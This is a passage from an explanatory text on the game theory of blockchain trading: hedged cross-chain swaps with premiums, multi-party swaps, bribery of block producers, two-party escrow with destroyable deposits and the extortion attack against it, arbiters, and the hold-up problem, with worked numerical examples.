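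Traders can make the risk very small, though, by protecting large deposits with smaller ones, which Xue and Herlihy call bootstrapping. Let A and B be the values of Alice's and Bob's assets, and suppose each trader accepts 1/P of a locked amount as compensation. In the last round before the swap, Bob deposits A/P. Alice deposits B/P to compensate Bob, plus another A/P to cover the deposit he would lose if she left, for a total of (A + B)/P.

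These deposits need protection too, so the traders add an earlier round in which Bob goes first. He has to protect Alice's (A + B)/P and cover the deposit that she makes to protect his A/P. His deposit is therefore

[(A + B)/P + A/P] ÷ P = (2A + B)/P²,

and hers is A/P². Each earlier round adds another A to the larger deposit and divides the result by P. With r rounds, the first deposit of all is

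(rA + B)/P^r,

and the other trader's deposit in that round is A/P^r.

In Xue and Herlihy's example, a $1,000,000 swap has 1% premiums and three rounds. A and B are both $1,000,000 and P is 100, so the first deposit is $4,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $4.

| Round | Alice locks | Bob locks | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deposits | $4 | $1 | Alice |
| Second deposits | $100 | $300 | Bob |
| Third deposits | $20,000 | $10,000 | Alice |
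| The swap | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Alice |

At every stage after the first, a trader whose money gets stuck receives a payment equal to 1% of that money. Extra rounds don't keep the first deposit at risk for longer, but they add transactions. A fourth round would reduce the first deposit to 5 cents, which is probably less than the fees.

The 1% premium compensates Bob for the delay but doesn't hold Alice to the deal. Leaving after Bob has locked his asset costs her a net $10,000, but if the asset's price has fallen 5%, leaving saves her $50,000. With 5% premiums, three rounds of deposits would start at $500 and five rounds at less than $2. Alice would need $100,000 for her last deposit, on top of the million she is trading.

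### Swaps among many parties

Some swaps need more than two parties because no two of them want each other's assets. Suppose Alice owes an asset to Bob, Bob owes one to Carol, and Carol owes one to Alice. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (Clark, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) represents such a swap as a directed graph, with a point for each party and an arrow from sender to recipient for each transfer. A party accepts any result in which it keeps everything it owned or receives everything it was due.

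Some parties, called leaders, create the secrets and lock their assets first. Everyone else waits to lock theirs until all the assets they are due to receive are locked. Every loop of arrows therefore needs at least one leader, or everyone in the loop would wait for someone else to start. In the example, Alice can be the only leader. She locks her asset, then Bob locks his, then Carol locks hers. Alice uses the secret to claim Carol's asset, Carol uses it to claim Bob's, and Bob uses it to claim Alice's.

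Ordinary HTLCs are enough for this ring, but not if each of the three also trades with both of the others. Clark and colleagues prove exactly which graphs ordinary HTLCs can handle. The simplest have one party that belongs to every loop. Larger ones are made of such groups joined in a tree, where neighbouring groups share a single party. If Alice, Bob and Carol all trade with each other, the loop between any two leaves out the third, so no party belongs to every loop. Herlihy's general protocol can handle this case, but its contracts must store the whole graph, and each party learns about the others' transfers.

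Premiums designed for two parties also stop working when there are more. Suppose Bob and Carol both owe Alice an asset, and Bob locks his but Carol doesn't. If Alice reveals her secret, Bob can take her asset even though she gets nothing from Carol. If she keeps it hidden, she has to pay Bob a premium even though Carol caused the failure.

Xue and Herlihy use two premiums for each transfer. The sender deposits an escrow premium, which goes to the recipient if the sender doesn't lock the asset in time. The recipient deposits a redemption premium, which goes to the sender if the recipient doesn't present the secret in time.

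Suppose each party in the ring should receive 1 coin if its asset is locked but not traded. Bob is the last to use the secret, so he deposits a redemption premium of 1 for Alice. Carol deposits 2 for Bob, because he may have to pay Alice 1 and should have 1 left. Alice deposits 3 for Carol, who may have to pay Bob 2 and should also have 1 left. Each escrow premium is 3, enough to cover what Alice would lose by withholding her secret after another party failed to lock an asset.

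| | Escrow premium | Redemption premium | Total deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3, for Bob | 3, for Carol | 6 |
| Bob | 3, for Carol | 1, for Alice | 4 |
| Carol | 3, for Alice | 2, for Bob | 5 |

If all three lock their assets and Alice never reveals the secret, she pays Carol 3 coins, Carol pays Bob 2, and Bob pays Alice 1. Bob and Carol each gain 1 coin, and Alice loses 2. If Bob never locks his asset, Carol won't lock hers either, but the 3 coins she receives from Bob cover the 3 she owes Alice.

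In a larger ring, Alice's redemption premium grows by 1 coin for each extra party. Xue and Herlihy show that the growth stays linear whenever there is only one path between any two parties. When there are many paths, each party may have to pay several others, who may have to pay several more. If Alice, Bob and Carol all trade with each other, Bob needs 5 coins from Alice: 1 to keep, 1 for Alice, and 3 for Carol, who has to keep 1 and pay 1 to each of the others. Carol needs 5 for the same reason, so Alice deposits 10. Under the same rule, she would deposit 48 coins with four parties and 260 with five.

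In a complete graph, where everyone trades with everyone, the leader's premium therefore grows exponentially with the number of parties. Xue and Herlihy state that bootstrapping makes this growth linear, using a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of parties. As in the million-dollar swap, however, the extra rounds shrink only the unprotected first deposit, and the leader still has to put up the full premium before the swap begins. If 1 coin is 1% of an asset's value, a leader among five parties needs 2.6 times that value for its own secret alone.

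*GumSwap* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings premiums to multi-party swaps on blockchains that can only check signatures. Its transaction fees are about a tenth of those in earlier contract-based designs, but it works only for the family of graphs that Clark and colleagues identified.

### Brokers and auctions

Premiums also help in the ticket deal, where Alice, the broker, locks nothing and loses only her 1-coin commission if she leaves. Xue and Herlihy have her deposit premiums that go to Bob and Carol if she drops out. A rival ticket seller who wants the deal to fail would then have to pay her more than the commission and premiums combined.

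Premiums are harder to apply to auctions. Suppose Alice auctions her tickets to Bob and Carol, and all three have to approve the result. Bob wins, and Carol withholds her approval out of spite. A premium could make Carol pay for this, but the same rule would punish Bob if he withheld approval because Alice was trying to take his money without handing over the tickets.

Xue and Herlihy take away the bidders' power to block the sale. Alice announces the winner on both blockchains, and the bidders can only copy her announcement from one to the other. If the contract holding the bids receives the wrong name or no name, it returns all the bids and pays each bidder a premium from Alice's deposit. The bidders deposit no premiums, since they can't lock up anyone else's assets.

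### Fewer transactions and faster exits

Nadahalli and colleagues dispute that the first party to lock assets must always risk a long wait. In their design, Alice and Bob prepare and sign the main transactions privately before publishing them. One locks Alice's coins together with Bob's premium, and another locks Bob's token together with Alice's premium. So Bob can't leave Alice's coins locked unless he has also put up money to compensate her.

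Alice's premium still needs a separate, earlier transaction, but that transaction has no timeout. If Bob leaves, she first moves her 100 coins so that nobody can use the prepared transaction, then reveals the secret to recover her premium. She only has to wait for the blockchain to confirm these steps. Nadahalli and colleagues don't count confirmation time as griefing, so their disagreement with Xue and Herlihy is partly about definitions. The design also works on Bitcoin without changes, but it is hard to extend to swaps across more than two blockchains.

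*Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* proposes Quick Swap, a protocol that lets either trader cancel early. Q is the cost of having Alice's coins locked for the full period. Bob first deposits Q, which he can take back at once if Alice does nothing. Alice then deposits 1.5Q and locks her coins, and Bob locks his token. To cancel, a trader reveals a cancellation secret, which returns that trader's deposit and lets the other side recover its asset. A trader who neither completes nor cancels by a short deadline loses the deposit.

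Quick Swap penalizes traders who stall but not those who change their minds. That is reasonable if idle money is the main concern, but it leaves both traders with a short free option to back out. The design also extends to a ring of traders, each depositing a premium to protect the next.

*4-Swap* reduces the number of transactions to four, the same as in a swap without premiums. Each of the two locking transactions combines one trader's asset with the other's premium, and each trader publishes the transaction that locks the other's asset. Suppose Alice holds the secret and publishes the transaction that locks Bob's token. Bob must then either publish the transaction that locks Alice's coins or take an early refund. If he does neither in time, Alice can claim his token without paying for it. This gives Bob a strong reason to respond, but he could also lose the whole token if his connection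 fails.

The proof that both traders will follow this protocol assumes that losing any premium costs more than the trader could gain from the exchange. A large enough price move would make that assumption false.

*HedgeSwap* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts premiums to two-party swaps on blockchains that only check signatures. On these blockchains, a separate timeout for the premium creates new problems because several refund periods can overlap. The protocol removes that timeout and, for valuable swaps, raises the premiums over several rounds.

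### Splitting the swap instead

Splitting a swap into small pieces, like the trade of silver for gold, avoids large deposits but needs four transactions for each piece. If Alice's option on the whole token is worth 2.5 coins and each transaction costs 0.05, her option on one of n equal pieces and the fees together come to

2.5/n + 0.2n.

That is 2.7 coins for a single swap, about 1.4 for four pieces and more than 4 for twenty. Splitting the swap helps, but the fees for additional pieces soon outweigh the benefit.

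A car title cannot be split, and splitting can backfire even for things that look divisible. Suppose agent A pays agent B 10 coins an hour for a ten-hour processing job whose result is worth 110 coins when finished but nothing before. After nine hours, A has paid 90 coins and has nothing it can use. A would now pay up to 110 coins for the last hour, while B would lose only half a coin by leaving. Splitting the payments has increased A's exposure, unless another supplier can continue the job from where B stopped.

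### Bribing block producers

All of these protocols rely on transactions reaching the blockchain before a deadline. Block producers, called miners on Bitcoin, choose which waiting transactions go into each block, and a trader can pay them to leave one out.

Suppose Alice sends the secret to claim the token. Her transaction is public while it waits to be confirmed, so Bob can copy the secret and claim her 100 coins. If he also bribes the producers on the token blockchain to ignore her claim until the timeout, he gets his token back too. In a hedged swap, he would also collect her deposit of 7, because the contract pays out whenever nobody has claimed the token, whatever the reason. A larger premium makes this fraud more profitable. *Rapidash*, by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, cites earlier work that found opportunities on Bitcoin and Ethereum where bribes of a few dollars could yield tens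 of thousands of dollars.

The usual defence requires Bob to reveal a second secret when he asks for a refund. If both his secret and Alice's are public, somebody must be trying to cheat, and any block producer can trigger a penalty that costs Bob his deposit. A bribed producer therefore risks another producer triggering the penalty first.

In *4-Swap*, the producer who triggers the penalty takes all the locked assets. This gives producers a reason to pay a trader to publish conflicting transactions, a problem called reverse bribery. Rapidash avoids this by giving the producer only a small reward and destroying the rest, but it doesn't protect a trader whose partner leaves.

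| Protocol | Transactions | Protects against griefing | Protects against bribery | Protects against reverse bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain atomic swap | 4 | No | No | No |
| Hedged swap | 6 | Yes, except for the first deposits | No | No |
| Grief-free swap | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Quick Swap | 8 | Yes | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Rapidash | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4-Swap | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

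The transaction counts come from *4-Swap*. Nadahalli and colleagues count eight transactions for the hedged swap because they count the return of each premium separately.

### When somebody outside pays for failure

Rapidash assumes that nobody outside the swap pays a trader to make it fail. *Fairness in the Wild* (Chung, Masserova and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In one example, Alice needs a swap with Bob to keep trading on an exchange, and her competitor Eve bribes Bob to sabotage it. Bob may then accept a loss on the swap itself.

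Deposits can make such an attack worse. In the exchange that Rapidash builds on, Bob buys a secret from Alice and deposits the price plus collateral. If Eve pays Alice to hurt Bob, Alice can withhold her secret until he publishes his own to ask for a refund. She then submits both secrets, which destroys his collateral. This costs Alice roughly the price Bob would have paid her, so she gains if Eve offers more than that. She could also use the threat to demand money from Bob, and the more collateral he has deposited, the more he would pay.

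Chung and colleagues respond by making Alice deposit collateral too. The penalty then destroys both her collateral and Bob's. Their goal is bounded maximin fairness, which means an honest party never ends up with a loss, as long as outside payments stay below a known limit and the other parties avoid strategies they could easily improve on.

The protection requires much more capital. Without outside payments, a cheating trader and its allied block producers have to win every block during the penalty period to keep their deposit. Let γ be their share of block production, τ the length of that period in blocks, x the value of the asset they hope to keep and c their deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if

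γ^τ ≤ c/(c + x).

If they produce 10% of blocks, the period lasts three blocks and the asset is worth 100 coins, a deposit of about 0.1 coins is enough.

With outside payments of up to E, the deposit has to be large enough that triggering the penalty always costs more than the cheaters could gain. If both assets have the same value x, the condition is

c > (x + γx + E)/(1 − γ).

For E = 50 and the same 10% share, each deposit has to exceed 160/0.9, or about 178 coins. Each trader needs a deposit on each of the two blockchains, so each has to lock up about 356 coins of collateral to swap 100. Even with E = 0, each trader would have to lock up about 244 coins.

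The traders also have to know the limit on outside payments in advance, and Eve has no reason to tell them how much she would pay. The guarantee against loss does not cover the cost of locking up 356 coins.

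## Two-party escrow and the threat to destroy the deposits

A swap contract only has to check whether a secret appeared on the blockchain before the deadline, but no contract can check whether a parcel has arrived. Suppose Alice wants to buy a used laptop from Bob for 100 coins. The laptop is worth 130 coins to her and 70 to him, so each would gain 30 from the sale. If Alice pays first, Bob may keep the money and the laptop. If Bob ships first, Alice may never pay.

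Marketplaces usually solve this by holding the money until the goods arrive, but then both sides have to trust the marketplace. Vice's *This Decentralized Bitcoin Market Is for Legal Stuff Only, Promise* appeared a week after the administrators of Evolution, a large illegal market, had apparently run off with their users' bitcoin. It describes BitHalo, David Zimbeck's program for trading without an intermediary. The buyer and seller pay deposits into a joint account, and money can leave it only if both sign.

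### The double deposit

*Validation of Decentralised Smart Contracts through Game Theory and Formal Methods* (Bigi, Bracciali and colleagues, 2015) explains that the account destroys itself unless both parties sign by the timeout. *The exploding Nash 2-of-2 NashX equilibrium*, a short note on the idea, calls such an account an "exploding box". Nagaev (2014) advises each party to deposit twice the price. Whoever received the goods or the money first could abandon a deposit smaller than the price and still profit.

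Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, analyses a common version in which the buyer deposits twice the price and the seller deposits the price once. For the laptop, it works like this:

1. Alice deposits 200 coins and Bob deposits 100.
2. Bob has a fixed period in which to ship the laptop.
3. Each of them reports either "delivered" or "not delivered".
4. If both report "delivered", the contract pays Bob 200 coins and Alice 100. If both report "not delivered", it returns the deposits. If the reports differ, it destroys all 300 coins.

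The table shows how many coins Alice and Bob gain or lose, leaving out the laptop itself.

| | Bob reports "not delivered" | Bob reports "delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports "not delivered"** | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice −200, Bob −100 |
| **Alice reports "delivered"** | Alice −200, Bob −100 | Alice −100, Bob +100 |

The usual argument for this contract is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by lying if the other is honest. If the laptop arrived and Alice expects Bob to report that, she loses 100 coins by agreeing and 200 by denying it. If the laptop never arrived and Bob expects Alice to report that, he loses nothing by agreeing and 100 coins by lying.

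The contract gives both parties an incentive to cooperate by making failure very expensive. Before Bob ships, Alice stands to gain 30 coins if the sale goes through and to lose 200 if the contract destroys the deposits, a difference of 230. In an ordinary escrow with a refund, the difference would be little more than the 30 she hoped to gain.

Bigi and colleagues made an early attempt to analyse such a contract formally. In their version, the buyer pays separately from the deposit. They find that the sale is likely to be completed if both deposits exceed the price and neither party walks out while waiting for the other. If the deposits are smaller than the price, both parties walk out at the start.

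They also simulated traders who are more likely to cheat when the deposit is small. The price was 10, and a trader who had already received the other's goods or money completed the deal with probability (deposit ÷ price)^r. An honest buyer had r = 0.5 and a more opportunistic seller had r = 1, so with a deposit of 5 the buyer completed the deal 71% of the time and the seller 50%. Over many trades, the buyer's chance of losing about 30% of its wealth reached 50%, while the seller's never exceeded about 2%. The buyer was worst off with deposits around half the price, which were too small to prevent cheating but large enough to be a significant loss when the contract destroyed them.

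In the model by Bigi and colleagues, the parties can confirm a sale only after the goods and the payment have both moved, so the model leaves out a seller who ships nothing and confirms anyway.

### The party that reports first

Goharshady's attack uses that move. Bob keeps the laptop and reports "delivered" as soon as the reporting period opens. His report is now on the blockchain, where Alice can see it and he can't withdraw it. If she truthfully reports "not delivered", she loses 200 coins. If she agrees with his lie, she loses 100. If Alice cares only about her own money, she agrees, and Bob collects 100 coins without delivering the laptop.

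The equilibrium argument fails because it assumes that neither party sees the other's report before choosing. Unlike agent B's first demand in the processing deal, the threat to destroy the deposits is credible, because Bob has already moved and only Alice still has a choice.

Alice can do the same to Bob. Suppose he ships the laptop and she reports "not delivered" before he reports anything. He can agree and get his deposit back, or contradict her and lose it. He does better by agreeing, so Alice gets the laptop for free.

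The contract therefore rewards whoever reports first. Reporting first is worth 100 coins to either of them, since the first report decides whether Alice pays. Either could pay a high transaction fee to get ahead of the other, and the block producers would collect it.

A variant in the documentation for Solidity, a programming language for smart contracts, avoids the race by releasing the money only when the buyer confirms delivery. The deposits stay locked even if both parties agree that nothing arrived. This prevents Bob's false report, but Alice's money stays locked until she confirms, so Bob can ship nothing and wait for her to give in.

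### Why sealed reports don't help

Designers of blockchain auctions faced a similar problem, because a bidder who could see the other bids would offer slightly more. They had each bidder submit a hash of the bid combined with a random number, and reveal the bid and the number after everyone had submitted. Alice and Bob could submit their reports in the same way.

Sealing works in an auction because bidders want to keep their bids secret, but Bob wants Alice to know his report. He can send her the report and the random number, and she can check that they produce the hash he submitted. She then faces the same choice as before.

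Goharshady considers a defence in which Alice can claim all 300 coins if she submits Bob's report and random number before he reveals them. This makes it dangerous for Bob to send the letter, but he can prove what he reported without revealing the random number.

To do so, he puts 1,000 coins into a second contract that returns them only if he later presents a random number that, combined with the report "delivered", produces his hash. Alice never learns the number, but she can read the contract and see that Bob would lose 1,000 coins if he had reported anything else. The second contract works like agent B's forfeit in the processing deal.

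### The impossibility theorem

Goharshady proves that the attack also works on any other escrow contract that meets six conditions, called axioms in the proof, even if the contract uses more rounds of messages or different penalties.

| Axiom | What it requires of the contract | How the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | It collects deposits, allows time for delivery, then lets the parties interact and pays out | Bob only has to copy the last phase |
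| Liveness | No rational party stops responding halfway | Every pair of strategies has a definite result |
| Termination | It ends by a fixed time | Bob knows how long to lock his side deposits |
| Agreement | If both accept that the good arrived, the price moves from buyer to seller; if both accept that it didn't, no money moves | Bob gains the price if Alice goes along with him |
| Incentives | If they disagree, the buyer loses more than the price | Alice does better by going along |
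| Boundedness | Neither party can gain or lose more than some amount m | Bob knows how large his side deposits must be |

Bob has to convince Alice that he will act throughout as if he had delivered the laptop. He deploys two side contracts.

The first holds 2m + 1 coins and contains a copy of the escrow's last phase. Bob gives it the signed messages from the real escrow, and it returns his deposit only if they show him acting as a seller who delivered. His best and worst possible results from the escrow differ by at most 2m coins, so acting differently could never make up for losing 2m + 1.

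Bob might cheat by showing the copy one set of messages and sending the real escrow another. The second side contract prevents this with a deposit of 4m + 3 coins. If Alice can produce two signed records in which Bob followed different strategies, she gets the whole deposit. Cheating could gain Bob at most 2m coins in the escrow and save him 2m + 1 in the first side contract, for a total of 4m + 1, which is less than the deposit he would lose.

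Alice can now predict what Bob will do. Under the incentives axiom, she loses more by contradicting him than by paying for a laptop she never received, so she pays.

In the laptop sale, m is 200, and Bob needs side deposits of 401 and 803 coins. He puts up 1,204 coins in total to steal 100, but he gets the deposits back. At 10% interest a year, locking them up for a week would cost him about 2.3 coins.

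The theorem is that every strictly two-party escrow for a physical good lets the seller take payment without delivering. The proof assumes that both parties are rational, that the blockchain can run arbitrary programs, and that Bob can get his transactions onto the blockchain before Alice. Under these assumptions, a designer must bring in a third party, rely on people who will punish a cheat at their own expense, or accept extortion.

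### How strong are the assumptions?

The incentives axiom requires Alice to lose more than the price when the reports differ. Goharshady justifies this by arguing that she must not be able to save money by denying a real delivery, but losing exactly the price would be enough to prevent that.

Suppose Alice deposits only 100 coins. If Bob falsely reports "delivered", she loses 100 whether she agrees or not. Telling the truth costs her nothing, so even a slight dislike of being cheated is enough to make her refuse to agree. But this version doesn't stop Alice from extorting Bob. If she receives the laptop and reports "not delivered" first, he still has to agree to get his deposit back.

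In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, the party that deploys a contract first leads the game, so Alice, the buyer, might try to bind herself before Bob does. She would need a contract that makes her report "delivered" only if the laptop arrives, but no contract can enforce that rule without a way to check whether the laptop arrived.

To protect herself, Alice could commit to reporting "not delivered" whatever happens. Bob would then gain nothing by lying, but he would also gain nothing by shipping the laptop, so there would be no sale. She could instead commit to contradicting Bob whenever he reports first. He would then wait for her report, and she would have the power he had before, because she could take the laptop and deny receiving it.

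Alice, the buyer, can respond to whether the laptop arrived, even though the contract can't. Contradicting Bob when he lies costs her an extra 100 coins and turns his gain of 100 into a loss of 100. She will do it if punishing him is worth more than 100 coins to her.

Bob doesn't know which buyers would do this. If a share π of them refuse to go along, cheating earns him on average

100(1 − π) − 100π = 100 − 200π.

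An honest sale earns the seller 30, so he does better by being honest if more than 35% of buyers would refuse to give in. A fraudster with no laptop to sell would earn nothing if he didn't cheat, so he is deterred only if more than 50% would refuse. An AI agent built only to protect its owner's balance would always give in, unless its developer gave it a known policy of refusing.

**Repeated deals.** Bob may want to keep selling. Suppose each honest sale brings a chance δ of another, and cheating once ends his business. He then earns 30/(1 − δ) on average if he stays honest and 100 if he cheats, so he earns more by being honest if δ is above 70%.

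For this to work, future buyers have to find out that he cheated. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, suggests that a public blockchain helps, because buyers can look up a seller's past transactions. But in the double-deposit contract, an extorted sale looks like an honest one, since both parties report "delivered". If Alice refuses and the contract destroys the deposits, the record shows a dispute but not who lied. Alice can complain elsewhere, but a dishonest buyer could make the same complaint. Bob can also start again under a new name unless something ties his account to his identity.

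Schwartzbach cites Chrysanthos Dellarocas, who found that a long-lived seller facing many short-term buyers can have a strong reason to be honest. That reason is strongest while the seller is building a reputation and weakens afterwards, so the seller with the longest record may not be the safest choice for an unusually large purchase.

**Goods that a program can check.** The theorem covers only physical goods, because a contract can often check digital ones. If Alice and Bob agree on the hash of a file, a contract can check whether a file matches it. FairSwap, a protocol that Schwartzbach describes, uses this kind of check to deliver a digital good if and only if the seller receives the money. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) also uses two deposits for digital goods. According to Schwartzbach, it proves that honesty is the only solution by backward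 induction if the deposits are large enough.

A program can also check the answer to some problems without knowing it in advance. In 2016, a buyer paid bitcoin for the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, under a protocol that guaranteed the solution was correct. Other digital work is harder to specify. A contract can check that an overnight job produced a file in the right format, but may be unable to check whether a market forecast in that file is any good.

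### Letting an arbiter settle disputes

Schwartzbach proposes an escrow contract that calls in an arbiter only if the parties disagree. Alice puts the laptop's price of 100 coins into escrow, and Bob is supposed to ship the laptop. If she is unhappy, she opens a dispute by wagering λ coins that the arbiter will side with her. If Bob gives up, she gets everything back. If he matches her wager, the arbiter looks at the evidence. The winner gets the 100 coins and its own wager back, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

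The wager has to be small enough for an honest party to risk it and large enough to scare off a dishonest one. Let γ be the chance that the arbiter decides wrongly. If Bob shipped the laptop and Alice lies, he should match her wager, which requires

100(1 − γ) − λγ > 0.

If he shipped nothing and Alice disputes, he should give up, which requires

100γ − λ(1 − γ) < 0.

Both conditions hold if

100γ/(1 − γ) < λ < 100(1 − γ)/γ.

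A wager can fall between these limits only if γ is below one half, meaning the arbiter is right more often than wrong. In that case, a wager equal to the price always works. Schwartzbach also shows that changing what winners and losers receive can't remove the requirement that γ be below one half.

Suppose the arbiter errs 10% of the time and each wager is 100 coins. Bob ships nothing and deploys a side contract that forces him to match any wager, so Alice knows he will fight. If she disputes anyway, she has a 90% chance of getting all her money back and a 10% chance of losing 200 coins, for an average loss of 20. If she gives in, she loses 100. She therefore disputes, and Bob loses 80 coins on average.

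Schwartzbach's analysis doesn't include side contracts, but this example shows how much a party could still extract with one. Alice would pay Bob up to 20 coins to avoid the dispute. If Bob did ship and Alice binds herself to dispute anyway, he would also pay her up to 20 coins. In general, the most either would pay is the arbiter's error rate multiplied by the sum of the price and the wager.

| Chance that the arbiter is wrong | Wagers that work | Honest seller's average gain from fighting, with a wager of 100 | Most that a bound extorter can demand |
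|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 to 900 | 80 | 20 |
| 25% | 33 to 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 67 to 150 | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | Only 100, with no positive reason to be honest | 0 | 100 |

The last row shows a coin toss. Schwartzbach includes it because the two parties can use cryptography to toss a fair coin without an outsider. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but a dishonest party does no worse than an honest one. The coin toss does not protect Alice against an extorter who can bind itself, because she loses 100 coins on average whether she fights or gives in.

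The contract therefore depends on finding an arbiter who is usually right. A random jury with no stake in the decision may not read the evidence, in which case its verdict is no better than a coin toss. Kleros, a service that recruits jurors over a blockchain, rewards those who vote with the majority and penalizes the rest. If jurors expect one another to vote for the truth, each has a reason to do the same. But when Schwartzbach wrote in 2020, nobody had measured how often Kleros decided wrongly.

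Either party may also try to stall. Schwartzbach suggests an extra deposit that shrinks if its owner responds slowly. For example, if there is no penalty for replying within 24 hours and the timeout is 72 hours, a party that replies after 48 hours loses half of this deposit. The penalty-free period protects people with a slow connection, but it also lets a dishonest party delay for a day without losing any money.

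### What an arbiter can demand

A mediator's power depends partly on who controls the money. Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues compare several arrangements in *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies*. In the simplest, which the illegal market Silk Road used, the buyer sends the money to the mediator, who can keep it. A better arrangement puts the money in an account with three keys, one each for the buyer, the seller and the mediator, and any two keys can release it. If the buyer and seller agree, they don't need the mediator. If they disagree, the mediator can decide which of them gets the money but can't take it alone.

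The mediator can still side with whoever offers a bribe. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that no protocol can prevent this, because a mediator who can settle a dispute must be able to give the money to one party over the other's objection. Bob could therefore ship nothing, share the 100 coins with the mediator, and leave Alice with no remedy inside the contract.

A mediator can also demand payment for making any decision at all. Once Alice and Bob disagree, neither can release the 100 coins without the mediator. Alice would pay up to 100 coins for a decision in her favour, and so would Bob. If the mediator loses nothing by leaving the dispute unresolved, only its reputation discourages it from demanding payment. Draft standards for commerce between AI agents give similar power to an evaluator, who decides whether the work is good enough to pay for.

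Goldfeder and colleagues propose a bond to discourage such demands. The mediator deposits as much as the buyer, and both sums stay locked behind a secret that only Alice and Bob know. Whoever collects the buyer's money must publish the secret, which lets the mediator recover its bond. A mediator that refuses to decide therefore can't get its 100 coins back. But Alice and Bob can also work together to withhold the secret and demand money from the mediator to release it, although their own 100 coins stay locked while they do.

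Another option is to split the power among several mediators, who decide by majority. The buyer and seller each choose the same number of mediators, then agree on one more. No single mediator can block a decision, and a party that wants to cheat has to win over a majority. But if each side picks its friends, the jointly chosen mediator has the deciding vote and can demand nearly as much as a sole mediator could.

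### Making an accusation free

Under the double deposit, Alice destroys her own money as well as Bob's if she contradicts his lie. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, Financial Cryptography 2026) uses a contract that destroys only the accused party's deposit. An accuser loses nothing, so the contract doesn't meet Goharshady's incentives axiom.

The protocol helps two players coordinate in a game that the contract can't observe. Both pay deposits, and the contract publicly recommends an action for each. It recommends only efficient outcomes, so the players have no reason to agree on something else. After playing, each player reports whether the other followed the recommendation. If a player reports a violation, the contract destroys the other's deposit.

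In one version of Chicken, both players get 6 if both swerve, and a player who dares while the other swerves gets 7. If the contract always recommends swerving, a deposit of 2 coins is enough to deter daring, as long as the other player reports it, because the player who dares then earns 7 − 2 = 5, which is less than 6. But a report never changes the reporter's own payoff, so players have no financial reason to tell the truth. Hubáček and Yeo suggest that a reputation system could give them one.

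If a false accusation costs the accuser nothing, he can also use it as a threat. Suppose Alice and Bob have each ended the game with 100 coins, and Bob threatens to report Alice falsely unless she pays him 15. Without a side contract, she has no assurance that paying will stop him. So he locks 20 coins in a contract and forfeits them if he breaks his word.

Hubáček and Yeo argue that Alice can now threaten Bob in return. Bob's 20 coins stay locked until she either pays or refuses. She can lock 20 coins of her own and demand 15 from him before she will decide. If he responds with another threat, he has to lock more money, and she can copy him again. Bob started, so if he has no more money than Alice, he runs out first and has to give in.

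The paper concludes that the protocol is safe from this kind of extortion if both players get the same payoff and neither can bring in outside money. If Bob has more money, Alice can't match him, and in the paper's model he can demand just under half of what he has. A court can reduce that amount. Bob's side contract is public evidence of extortion, so Alice will sue rather than pay if his demand is larger than her legal fees. This assumes the court can identify Bob and make him return her money.

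The protocol also requires both reports to arrive at the same moment. Since that is hard to arrange online, Hubáček and Yeo have the players encrypt their reports so that a computer needs a known minimum time to open them. By then, the deadline for reporting has passed.

Alice's counter-threat works only because Bob's money stays locked until she decides. Bob could try to avoid this by adding a deadline to his side contract, after which her silence counts as a refusal and he gets his 20 coins back once he has reported her. The ban on outside money is hard to enforce, because Bob may have a second wallet or borrow from someone else. Equal payoffs also don't guarantee equal funds. In the laptop sale, Alice and Bob each gain 30, but Bob receives 100 coins while Alice receives a laptop, which she can't lock in a contract to counter his threats.

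## Hold-up: investing before the price is settled

An escrow contract can return a party's deposit but not money the party has already spent preparing for the deal. A seller may have to redesign a product or install equipment for one buyer before the two have settled a price. The buyer can then hold up the seller by offering a low price, just as agent A could offer agent B only 60 coins for a finished job. Economists have proposed several contracts to prevent this, and in experiments people and AI agents have responded to them quite differently.

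### The game

Suppose a seller can adapt a water treatment unit to fit the tanks of one buyer, an aquarium. Adapting the unit costs $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, for a net gain of $4,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it, but a court can't verify this, so a contract can't make the price depend on the adaptation.

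The seller decides first. The buyer then offers a price in whole numbers, the seller accepts or rejects it, and the game ends. Backward induction gives the result:

1. The seller accepts any offer above 0, because it has no other customer and can't recover the 8 either way.
2. The buyer therefore offers 1, whether or not the seller has adapted the unit.
3. The seller ends up with 1 − 8 = −7 if it adapts the unit and 1 if it doesn't, so it doesn't.

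The parties trade the unadapted unit and forgo the gain of 4. Suppose the seller had adapted the unit because it expected a price of 15. It would gain 7 if the buyer paid that price and lose 8 if the buyer did not buy, so its exposure would be 7 − (−8) = 15, although it had spent only 8.

The buyer is so strong here because the rules make its offer final. If the seller rejected an offer of 1 for an adapted unit, the buyer would lose 21 and want to make a better offer. But more balanced bargaining may not solve the problem. If the parties split the unit's value equally, the price is 11 with the adaptation and 5 without it, so adapting costs the seller 8 but raises the price by only 6. The seller would need to capture more than two-thirds of the added value for adapting to be worthwhile.

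Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, credit the first descriptions of the hold-up problem to Klein and colleagues, who used the example of the printing press, and to Oliver Williamson. They credit the early mathematical analysis to Grout, to Grossman and Hart, and to Hart and Moore. Engel and Helland explain in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?* that competition protects both sides before they make a deal, but afterwards each can trade only with the other. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

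The two companies could avoid the problem by merging. But as Holden and Malani (2019) point out in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, a supplier with several large customers can't merge with all of them. Most companies therefore have to rely on contracts.

### Three contracts at the same price

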